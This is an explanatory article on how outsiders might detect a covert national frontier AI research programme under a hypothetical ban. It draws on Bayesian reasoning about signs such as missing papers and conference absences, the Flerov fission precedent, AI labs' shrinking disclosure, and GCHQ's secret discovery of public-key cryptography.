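# Observable indicators of a national frontier AI research programme

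## What a banned research programme would leave for outsiders to see

Observable indicators of a national frontier AI research programme are signs, visible from outside a state, that the state is working on the methods behind the most capable AI systems. They are a subject in arms control verification, the practice of checking whether parties to an agreement keep it. The subject arises from a proposal that governments halt the development of more capable AI and ban certain research as part of the halt. A state could sign such an agreement and break it in secret, so the other parties would want a way to detect this. The usual candidates are publications, conference attendance, hiring, researchers' movements, funding, purchases, and the code and models that a country's laboratories release.

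### Algorithmic research and the reason for restricting it

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers set these numbers through training, in which computers process large amounts of text or other data and adjust the parameters little by little until the model's output improves. How capable the model becomes depends mainly on computing power, data and algorithms, meaning the methods developers use to build, train and run it. Algorithmic research is work on those methods, and it typically produces more capability from the same hardware. For example, a researcher might find a model structure that learns more from the same text, a training procedure that wastes fewer calculations, or a way to run the finished model on fewer chips.

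For that reason, limits on chips alone would still allow some progress. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a durable halt has to address computing power, data and algorithms together, since progress in one can offset limits on another. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI. Suppose, for illustration, that an agreement caps the computing power for any single training run, and that each year researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability. After three years, a run at the cap would comply with the agreement but match a run eight times as large under the old methods.

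Experts disagree about how fast the leak would be in practice. Many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, and some of the most valuable improvements show a benefit only at scale. If most progress depends on large experiments, chip limits already slow research and a separate ban adds less. Scher notes that the extent of this dependence is not publicly established.

The boundaries of restricted research are also unsettled. The term here means whatever research an international agreement would forbid. For example, *Restricted Research*, a draft treaty article from If Anyone Builds It, would cover improved methods for creating frontier models that increase the models' capabilities or efficiency.

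### The diplomatic position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no binding international rule appears to restrict algorithmic research. The closest thing to a negotiation is a dialogue between the United States and China, which has so far been about accidents and misuse.

China and the United States held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington, at the end of which both sides announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a further exchange in November. The Chinese account in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) matches the White House text reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater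 Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

Little has come of it since. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced the agreement the next day. No written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the formal dialogue, but it is unclear whether that round took place.

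Even a successful round of talks would probably not have restricted research. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, named the likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("what the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss") as a common grading of AI risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a broader framework in which more countries have a voice. In mid-November, the incident channel still had no public definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, similarly thought the September results might already be close to the most that US–China relations allow.

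The American and Chinese governments are still in contact, however. On 3 December The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) expected a fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year within days. But Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and on 16 November his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. As far as the public record shows, nobody is negotiating a ban on AI research, so work on verifying one is preparation for a possible agreement.

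### Who might break a ban

Scher separates three kinds of violator, each of which would call for a different search. The first is a covert project that a state runs in breach of an agreement and hides from the other parties, with good security and perhaps a data centre that no outsider has located. The second is forbidden work inside a known company, such as OpenAI or the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Inspectors would already know where the company is, and would use auditors, code reviews and demands for records to learn what its staff were doing. The third is small independent groups, which have neither a state's protection nor a company's means. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, without a wholly new approach to AI. Some might publish their results or hold events out of conviction, and a search of public material would find them.

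The following discussion mainly concerns covert state projects. Such a project combines large resources with a reason for secrecy, and inspectors initially have no known site to visit, so detection depends more on outward signs than in the other cases. The cases can overlap. Under an arrangement called civilian cover, a state may place its secret team inside a well-known company or a university, where permitted work provides an innocent explanation for the staff, money and machines.

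### From decision to result

When a state that has signed a ban decides to break it, the decision leaves almost no trace. A few officials meet and someone drafts a secret order, and outsiders will learn of it only if one of them talks or an intelligence service intercepts a message. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective means of finding covert projects, and at this stage they are the only means, because all other traces come later.

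The programme also needs money. The finance ministry can create a vaguely titled budget line, enlarge an existing institute's grant, or pay through a company. An analyst who compares budgets year by year or reads public tenders may notice spending growth with no obvious purpose. But governments fund AI for many lawful reasons, any of which could explain a rising budget.

Recruits are harder to hide because suitable people are scarce. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate of the number of researchers who matter for frontier AI, though the possible range runs from a few thousand technical staff at the leading companies to tens of millions if one includes every software engineer. If the imaginary programme wants 200 specialists, outsiders may see job notices with an odd combination of skills and security requirements, experts returning from abroad, or a cluster of people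 leaving their posts without naming a new employer. Former colleagues will notice and may gossip. These signs may be innocent, since private companies also hire whole teams and tell them to keep quiet.

The researchers need chips, power supply and cooling, all of which are bulky, and somewhere to put them. Buying or renting this equipment leaves invoices, shipping records and suppliers who remember the customer. Much useful research can run on very little hardware, but testing whether an idea works at scale takes much more, which makes the project easier to find.

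Once work begins in a banned programme, its researchers stop publishing it. Fewer papers appear under their names, they disappear from conference programmes and institute websites, and they may travel less. A ban would make this sign much less useful, because honest researchers would also stop publishing restricted research once they stopped doing it. Scher's estimate, which he labels a speculative guess, is that effort on frontier AI research would fall under an agreement to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Most frontier specialists in a state that complied perfectly would therefore stop publishing at about the same time as their counterparts in a state that cheated. What the specialists did next might still distinguish the two states, since people who have changed fields turn up elsewhere with new job titles and papers on permitted subjects.

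The programme's results may finally show up as changes in what the country's laboratories release. A public code repository may receive no more updates. A laboratory that used to publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, may stop, or may continue but omit the training methods from its technical reports. Commercial caution also produces all of these changes. A more interesting sign would be a released model that performs better than its known computing power and data can explain. Outside evaluators could look for such gains, but Scher concedes that nobody can yet predict well what abilities a given set of inputs will yield. Evaluators also cannot test a model that stays secret. A programme with a small hidden cluster might, however, train its final model on a large cluster that inspectors monitor, where a review of the training code could reveal an unpublished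 method.

All of this assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A state with such systems would need few recruits, so there would be fewer traces of people, such as job notices and missing papers, but outsiders could still look for the chips.

### How much a sign should change an estimate

Each of these traces also occurs in states with no secret programme. The likelihood ratio measures a trace's value as evidence. It is the chance of seeing the trace if a secret programme exists, divided by the chance of seeing it if none does. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of a programme, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged, however suspicious the trace looks.

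How much a sign should change the estimated probability that a state runs a secret programme depends on the prior, which is the probability before the sign appeared. Ideally the prior comes from the base rate, how often states in a similar position run secret programmes. The numbers in the following example are invented and are not estimates for any real state.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 states, or 5%, have a secret programme, and that leading researchers publish fewer papers in 80% of the states with a programme and in 40% of those without one. The drop in papers then appears in 40 states with a programme and 380 without one. If an analyst observes the drop in a state, the probability that the state has a programme is 40 out of 420, or about 10%. This is roughly double the original 5%, but the state is still far more likely not to have a programme.

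Now suppose that groups of senior researchers leave for an undisclosed employer in 30% of the states with a programme and 1% of those without. On average, 15 of the 50 states with a programme and 9.5 of the 950 without one would show this sign. The probability that a state showing it has a programme is therefore 15 out of 24.5, or about 61%. Most secret programmes in this example never produce the sign, but it is still much stronger evidence than the drop in papers because states without a programme rarely produce it.

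The calculation is shorter in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 5% is 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The drop in papers has a likelihood ratio of 80/40 = 2, which raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 2 to 19, a probability of 2/21, or about 10%. The unnamed employer has a likelihood ratio of 30/1 = 30, which raises the same starting odds to 30 to 19, a probability of 30/49, or about 61%.

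| Invented sign | Seen in states with a programme | Seen in states without one | Probability if seen | Probability if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer papers | 80% | 40% | 10% | 1.7% |
| Unnamed employer | 30% | 1% | 61% | 3.6% |

The last column follows from the same rule. The likelihood ratio for the absence of a sign is the chance of not seeing the sign if a programme exists, divided by the chance of not seeing it if none does. If researchers publish as much as ever, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, and the probability falls from 5% to 1.7%. If nobody has left for an unnamed employer, the ratio is 70/99, about 0.7, and the probability falls only to 3.6%. A drop in publishing is therefore weaker evidence for a programme than departures to an unnamed employer, but its absence is stronger evidence against one. Both figures assume that somebody looked for the sign and would have seen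 it if it were there. If a government publishes no job notices, failing to find a suspicious one is not evidence either way.

Ratios also change once a state learns what observers are looking for. If officials give every recruit a plausible cover employer, the unnamed employer might appear in 3% of states with a programme instead of 30%. Its ratio then drops to 3, and seeing the sign raises a prior of 5% to only 14%.

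An accusation based on a 61% probability would be wrong about two times in five. A request for an inspection, or a closer look by an intelligence service, needs much less certainty. Even the 10% may be enough if the inspection is cheap and the danger is large.

### Signs that travel together

An analyst will usually have several signs to weigh. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios only if seeing one sign makes another no more or less likely, both among states with a programme and among states without one. The signs of a research programme seldom meet that condition. For example, missing papers and missing conference talks have a common cause, because researchers who have written no papers have none to present.

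Suppose, again with invented numbers, that conference talks drop in 80% of states with a programme and 40% of those without, the same figures as for papers. Multiplying the two ratios of 2 gives a joint ratio of 4 and a probability of 17%. But suppose also that, among states where papers have dropped, talks drop too in 95% of those with a programme and 90% of those without. Both signs then occur together in 76% of states with a programme and 36% of those without, so the joint ratio is only about 2.1. The probability is 10%, about the same as from the missing papers alone. Wrongly multiplying the ratios of five such signs would give a ratio of 32 and a probability of 63%, higher than the probability from the unnamed employer, even though one large company's decision to stop publishing might explain the whole pattern.

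Two signs together are occasionally stronger evidence than the product of their separate likelihood ratios would suggest. Researchers ordinarily stop publishing when they join private firms, and those at public universities ordinarily draw state salaries while they publish. It is less ordinary for a group to stop publishing and stay on the state payroll, though routine classified defence work would explain some cases. If this combination appeared in 70% of states with a programme and 5% of those without one, its likelihood ratio would be 14, which would raise a prior probability of 5% to 42%. Estimating the joint ratio requires asking how often the whole combination occurs for innocent reasons.

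### Existence, size and content

An outsider may want to know whether an organised effort exists, how large it is, or whether its work is forbidden, and a sign that helps answer one of these questions can be useless for another. A cluster of vanished specialists suggests that somebody has assembled a team. Electricity consumption and chip purchases indicate size, but only loosely for algorithmic research, where a few well-chosen experiments may matter more than a large building. None of these signs shows much about whether the work is forbidden, because a state that runs existing models for its hospitals, or funds research that the agreement permits, employs similar people and uses the same machines.

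The likelihood ratio therefore has to match the question. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a defence institute advertises for a hundred machine-learning researchers, and that such notices appear in 90% of states with a sizeable military AI effort of any kind and in 3% of states without one. As evidence that an effort exists, the notice has a ratio of 30. Now suppose that, among states with such an effort, the notice appears in 90% of those whose work includes restricted research and in 85% of those whose work is wholly lawful. The ratio is then 1.06, so the notice is almost no evidence that the state is cheating.

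The content of the research is the hardest thing to establish from outside, and under a ban it determines whether a state has broken the agreement. Establishing it generally requires access to the work itself or to somebody who has done it. Researchers tend to write down their ideas and experiments, as Scher points out, so a secret programme will often have a paper trail, but reaching it requires an informant, a successful intelligence operation or an inspector with the right to search.

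## Missing papers, from nuclear fission in 1940 to AI companies today

The best-known example of someone inferring a secret programme from missing papers is Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist. In 1942 he noticed that American journals no longer carried new work on nuclear fission and correctly concluded that the United States was building an atomic bomb. How far his success supports the method depends partly on why the papers had stopped.

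### How physicists stopped publishing on fission

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus, such as uranium's, by a neutron. German chemists discovered it in December 1938. If each split releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction that can release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction would not work.

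The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), pieced together what happened next from private letters and interviews. In February 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a fission team in Paris. He warned that fission might lead to bombs and said he would cable if American physicists agreed to withhold results. They had not agreed, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!". Fermi wrote to Joliot two days after Szilard did, without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

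The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. Fermi disliked secrecy but accepted a majority vote, and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the group's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Authors would still send papers to journals, to prove who had been first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and Niels Bohr promised support, although Bohr doubted that the findings would stay secret.

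Joliot refused because he believed in open science and expected somebody else to publish if he did not, which might cost him the money he needed to develop nuclear power. He and his colleagues also doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany, and a news release had misled them into thinking that a Washington laboratory had already announced the main result. Henry Smyth's official American history of 1945, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, blames a letter in the *Physical Review* instead, but Weart worked from the cables. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

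When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America mostly continued. Szilard withheld his paper on reactor design in February 1940. That spring George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and chose deuterium instead, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might have changed the course of the war.

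The last important leak came on 15 June 1940, when the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a new element, neptunium. This was the first step towards plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, but neither man had seen the connection. Other physicists had, and some protested from as far away as Britain.

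Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to journal editors proposing that they send him papers they had doubts about publishing. He would circulate the papers to a small committee, which would advise whether to print them. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks, by Weart's account, the committee controlled all American publication on fission. The scheme was voluntary, and physicists ran it without the government.

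### Flerov's letter

The German invasion of June 1941 stopped Soviet nuclear research, and Flerov, then 28, joined the armed forces. He already wanted the research to resume, and in December 1941 he got leave to travel to Kazan, where he told senior academicians that an atomic bomb was possible. They listened with interest but made no decision.

Flerov found more evidence in American journals, which were printing no new papers on nuclear physics. This made him more determined, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books. He had a personal reason to look, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron striking it. American physicists did not respond to this important result. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin later recalled that this silence helped convince the Soviets that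 an American bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's history site, takes his remark from a book about the hydrogen bomb by the American physicist Herbert York.

Flerov wrote to several people, including his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes that letter, which included pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942. He asked for a meeting of scientists and warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. Nobody has established whether Stalin saw the letter. In September 1942 Stalin authorised the resumption of nuclear research, and in 1943 the authorities recalled Flerov from the army to take part.

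### Testing the inference

Flerov's conclusion was correct in April 1942, but the same reasoning would have been mostly wrong in August 1940. By then Breit's committee had stopped American publication on fission, and the United States was barely working on a bomb. According to Smyth, the army and navy had set aside $6,000 for materials, and the first research contract, for $40,000, began in November. A year later there were sixteen projects, totalling about $300,000. In December 1941 the government decided to expand the work. For roughly a year and a half, the papers were missing because physicists feared a bomb, while the government's effort to build one remained small.

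Physicists also stopped publishing on uranium because they had moved to other war work. By November 1941 the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar despite its name, had an approved budget of several million dollars, at least ten times the sum for uranium. Radar drew away many physicists who had worked on the nucleus. McMillan left Berkeley for the laboratory in November 1940, a few months after his neptunium letter caused such alarm. An observer who noticed that he had stopped publishing on uranium might easily have concluded that he was working on a bomb. Smyth reports that war work occupied so many physicists that Breit's committee soon had almost no papers to review. Much of the silence that Flerov observed would therefore have occurred without censorship.

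The Soviet Union is a counterexample. Its nuclear physicists had also stopped publishing, but because most of them were doing other war work. Soviet nuclear research halted in June 1941 and resumed only in September 1942, according to a history of the Soviet atomic industry in Physics Today. An American reading Soviet journals in April 1942 could have written Roosevelt a letter like Flerov's, wrongly warning of a secret Soviet bomb programme.

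Flerov had more evidence than a general decline in physics. Fission had been among the most exciting subjects in science, foreign journals had covered it regularly before the war, and it had an obvious military use. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was already common knowledge in 1939. Some Soviet scientists had reached the idea from papers that did appear. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941), sent early that year, proposed a uranium weapon and relied mainly on foreign research. So Flerov started from a high prior, which the silence only had to raise a little.

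By the time Flerov wrote, Soviet intelligence had much better evidence. In September 1941 its London station reported on a secret British committee that had judged a uranium bomb feasible, and by March 1942 officials under Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief, had drafted a memorandum about it for Stalin. Such documents described actual research, its methods and its expected results, none of which Flerov could offer. His letter might still have been useful as an independent check, because Soviet leaders had reason to fear that the British were feeding Soviet agents a false story.

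Historians have not settled how much each source contributed to Stalin's decision. The archive that published a later letter from Kurchatov to Beria credits both the scientists' prodding and the intelligence reports. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* ("In 1913 the Russian physicist Georgy Flerov was born") tells the popular version, in which the army released Flerov after intelligence had confirmed the Western project. The question is sensitive in Russia. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes a bitter dispute over whether scientists or spies deserve more credit for the Soviet bomb, and stories about a lone physicist's deduction favour the scientists.

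German physicists had the same chance to notice the missing papers. They already knew that fission had military uses, because the German army had begun assigning physicists to the subject in September 1939, as Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts. But they seem to have drawn no conclusion about how far the Americans had got. In August 1945, ten leading German nuclear scientists interned at Farm Hall, an English country house, heard that an atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe it. They could have inferred from the missing papers that Americans were working on fission, but not that the Americans were ahead.

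American scientists suspected that Germany was working on a bomb partly because of a report that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin had been given over to uranium research. The US government's uranium committee knew of the report by April 1940. It was broadly right, but the fear it fed was exaggerated, since the German project never advanced very far.

Flerov's one correct guess is not enough to estimate a likelihood ratio. People remember him because he was right, and nobody has collected the letters of others who wrongly saw something sinister in gaps in the journals.

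### How AI companies came to withhold their methods

Flerov could notice the missing papers because physicists had normally published their work. AI research had a similar norm until recently. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the model structure that nearly all chatbots now use, and competitors were free to use it.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), by Tom Brown and colleagues, is a good example of the old practice. It reported that the largest model had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. It also listed the sources of the text, the proportions in which OpenAI mixed them, and the main training settings. OpenAI sold access to the model without releasing it, but a well-funded rival could follow much of the method.

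Three years later OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report of about a hundred pages, most of which concerned test scores and risks. The report did not disclose the model's size, hardware, computing power or training method, or how OpenAI had assembled the data. It cited competition and safety as the reasons.

Google also restricted publication. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world — until ChatGPT caught up* (The Washington Post, 2023) reported that the company had told its researchers to share papers only after their work had gone into products. *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* (Financial Times, 2025) reported further restrictions at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Current and former researchers described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators,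 and a review process that made publication harder. DeepMind continued to publish hundreds of papers a year, so anyone who counted them without sorting them by subject could have missed the change.

By 2025 the leading American companies usually released a new model with a system card, a document that covers tests and safety measures but gives little detail about training. The card for GPT-5, for instance, described the training data in general terms and omitted the model's size. OpenAI did publish the structure and parameter counts of two smaller open-weight models in the month it released GPT-5. The average score on Stanford University's *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. Changes in the questions and in the companies covered may explain part of that fall.

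AI companies still publish results, sometimes in large numbers. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. Mathematicians can study the theorems, and outsiders can infer that the model is very good at mathematics, but the proofs do not show how it was trained. A program that counted publications by organisation would have recorded a large increase in OpenAI's output that month, even if the company had disclosed no more about its AI methods than before.

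An analyst looking for a covert project therefore has a weaker signal than Flerov had. If a government took over part of a company that already hid its methods, the company's publications might not change. Missing papers would be a more useful sign for developers that still describe their methods in detail, such as DeepSeek in China, because outsiders could notice if those descriptions stopped.

Even people who don't have a ban in mind worry about how little public information there is on AI companies. In a 2026 report on AI systems that carry out AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommended that companies publish more about this trend and that American intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development. The report said that evaluating the risks properly would take more than open letters and the companies' private studies.

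### How to measure a drop in output

Flerov leafed through journals and noticed that papers on nuclear fission were missing. Modern databases allow a more systematic search, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already reads scientific literature for signs of undeclared work. An analyst would probably start from a list of researchers and track each one's papers, since a laboratory's total output can stay level even if its best researchers stop publishing.

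Matching papers to people is hard. Many Chinese researchers have the same name when written in Latin letters, so a database may merge two of them. It may also split one researcher's papers between two records when she changes employer. Authorship can also mislead. Google's technical report on its Gemini 2.5 models listed more than 3,000 contributors, so a simple count would credit each of them with a publication, although Google withheld much of their work from the report.

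The analyst next needs an expected count, the number of papers the group would have published if nothing unusual had happened. Last year's total is a crude estimate. A better one uses several years of data and compares the group with similar groups, so that the analyst does not mistake a change across the whole field for a change in one laboratory.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has averaged 60 papers a year and publishes 20 this year. If papers appeared independently and at a steady rate, the yearly totals would follow what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of the average:

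√60 ≈ 7.7

A total of 20 is more than five standard deviations below the average of 60. Chance alone would produce a total that low in about two years out of a billion.

Real papers are not independent, because one project may yield six of them and conference deadlines bunch them together. If the group's past totals followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, the fall would be 2.7 standard deviations, and one this large would occur by chance in about 0.4% of years. That is still unusual for one group, but an agency watching 1,000 such groups would expect about four falls of this size every year by chance.

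Comparison with other groups can weaken the finding further. If similar laboratories halved their output in the same year, the expected count falls from 60 to 30. The group is then only ten papers short, which is well within the normal variation for a group with such uneven output.

But if the analyst rules out chance and finds no general decline, the statistics show that something changed. The following two histories would produce the same total.

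In the first history, the laboratory's owner imposes a six-month delay on every paper from 1 January. Papers due in the second half of the year appear the following year, so the delay alone cuts the total from 60 to 30. Two researchers have also moved to a start-up, whose papers the analyst does not count, which removes another four. A few others have turned to medical imaging, and the analyst's search terms miss their six papers. The analyst therefore counts 20 papers, though nobody has done anything secret. In the second history, the government moves two thirds of the group into a covert project, and those who remain publish 20 papers.

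The analyst can test the innocent explanations. The two departed researchers will have new affiliations, and a search by name instead of topic will find the papers on medical imaging. The analyst can also wait a year. The delay lowers the total only in its first year, so the count should recover to about 40 in the first history, even if the other losses continue, and stay near 20 in the second. This test will fail if the owner keeps lengthening the delay.

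Changes in research take time to appear in print. In 1939 *Nature* printed the French team's estimate of neutron numbers fifteen days after the team mailed it, so a halt in the laboratory could show up in the journal within weeks. Machine-learning researchers can put a preprint online within days of finishing it, but a conference paper typically takes about half a year from submission to presentation. A group that enters a secret project in June may therefore still have a full programme of talks in December. Changes show up sooner in preprints, but authors choose when to post them, and a careful state could hold back finished papers and release them slowly after their authors had moved to secret work.

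### Conference attendance

Researchers also disappear from conferences, where machine learning researchers publish much of their best work. Their absence can show in the list of accepted papers, the programme of speakers, and the memories of colleagues who expected to meet them. But missing talks mostly repeat the evidence of missing papers. Attendance adds evidence only when it differs from the publication record, for example when researchers still have papers accepted but no longer come to present them.

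Even then, researchers may be absent because they could not enter the host country. NeurIPS, the largest annual machine-learning conference, met in San Diego in December 2025 and opened a second official site in Mexico City. The organisers cited crowding and the difficulty of obtaining visas. Six months earlier, President Trump had barred most travel to the United States by citizens of twelve countries, including Iran, and his government later extended the list. An Iranian researcher's absence from San Diego therefore provided almost no evidence of secret work.

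Sanctions can also disrupt conference attendance. Wired reported in March 2026 that NeurIPS had issued rules for that year's conference that would have excluded organisations, including major Chinese technology companies, that appeared on a broad set of American government lists. Chinese scientific bodies objected, and the China Association for Science and Technology, which has close ties to the state, said it would stop paying for scholars to attend. The organisers quickly narrowed the rules. Had the dispute continued, attendance from China might have fallen sharply in a single year for reasons unrelated to the absent researchers' work.

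Official travel advice is more ambiguous. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive to use as a bargaining chip. The advice indicates that the government considered these people's knowledge valuable, but not that it was running a secret programme. A state would have the same fears about engineers who build commercial products, and advice given to a whole industry does not single out the few people a covert project would employ.

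An analyst can separate some of these causes by comparing conferences. Researchers whom American visa rules keep away should still appear at meetings in Seoul or Rio de Janeiro, and a boycott of one conference should not affect attendance at others. If a few specialists stop attending everywhere while colleagues with the same nationality and employer continue, visas and boycotts are less likely causes, though illness, parenthood or an administrative job might still explain the absences. Remote presentation makes attendance records harder to interpret, since someone working at a site closed to foreigners can still give a talk by video.

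### What silence would mean under a ban

A ban on algorithmic research would remove the norm of open publication that made Flerov's inference possible. Researchers who obeyed the ban and those who secretly broke it would both stop publishing restricted work, so a fall in publications, however steep or well measured, would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of a covert programme. A paper on a forbidden method would be more informative, at least as evidence that somebody had broken the rules.

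The useful evidence would be what the specialists did afterwards. Suppose a state has 1,000 frontier researchers when a ban begins. If the state complies, 850 of them turn up in permitted fields within two years, with new papers or public jobs, and 150 leave no trace because they retire, enter private business or stop writing. If the state instead cheats by hiding 50 people who would otherwise have resurfaced, the number without a trace rises from 150 to 200.

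Outsiders would need to know that 150 was normal to recognise 200 as suspicious, and they would have no earlier ban to learn from. Other countries might offer a comparison, but their researchers would face different job markets and publishing habits, and an uncertainty of 50 either way would be enough to hide the whole project. Records collected before a ban would help if they covered people as well as papers. Even those records are incomplete because of commercial secrecy, since some of the most capable researchers already publish little under their own names.

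A covert project could also hide the gap from outside observers who count papers by letting its researchers publish harmless work. If each of its 50 researchers put their name to one permitted paper a year, they would be counted among those who had visibly changed fields, and the excess would disappear. The project might want to do this anyway to keep their careers alive. Szilard saw in 1940 that giving up publication was a real sacrifice for young physicists who had yet to make a name, and suggested extra pay to compensate them. Breit offered eventual credit instead.

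## Secret cryptography at British and American intelligence agencies

Cryptographers at intelligence agencies did not publish at all, so a discovery left no gap in the journals like the missing physics papers that Flerov noticed. In the 1970s researchers in Britain and the United States secretly knew of two methods that academics found only years later. These discoveries are probably the closest precedents for secret algorithmic research on AI, because a few people could work out both methods with very little equipment.

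### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

A cipher scrambles a message with a key, a secret number that the receiver also needs in order to unscramble it. Until the 1970s, sender and receiver had to share the key in advance, and armed forces had to produce, deliver and guard enormous quantities of keys. James Ellis worked on such problems at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalled that everyone, himself included, had thought secure communication was impossible without a shared secret.

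Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime Bell Telephone report about private calls. The recipient would add noise to the line so that anyone listening in couldn't make out the speaker's voice, then subtract the same noise at his own end. The two people shared no secret. Ellis wondered whether a written cipher could work the same way, and in bed one night he proved that it could in principle. He set out the proof in an internal report in January 1970.

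In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh explains the idea with padlocks. Bob leaves open padlocks at post offices and keeps the only key. Anyone can put a message in a box and lock it with one of the padlocks, but only Bob can open it. Ellis needed a mathematical equivalent, a calculation that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse, and neither he nor his colleagues could find one.

Clifford Cocks found a method of public-key encryption in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ from an unfinished doctorate in number theory. He told the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, in *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, that he heard about the problem from his mentor one afternoon and solved it at home that night. In his method, the receiver picks two large primes, keeps them secret and announces their product. Multiplying the primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is very hard if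 they are large enough.

For example, suppose the secret primes are 3 and 5, so the receiver announces 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power, which gives 32,768, divides by 15 and transmits the remainder, 8. The receiver recovers the message with a second exponent, 7, chosen because 7 × 15 = 105 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (5 − 1) = 8. Raising 8 to the 7th power gives 2,097,152, and dividing by 15 leaves 2. An eavesdropper who knows 15 and the transmitted 8 can find the second exponent by factoring 15 into 3 and 5. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to factor the product on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

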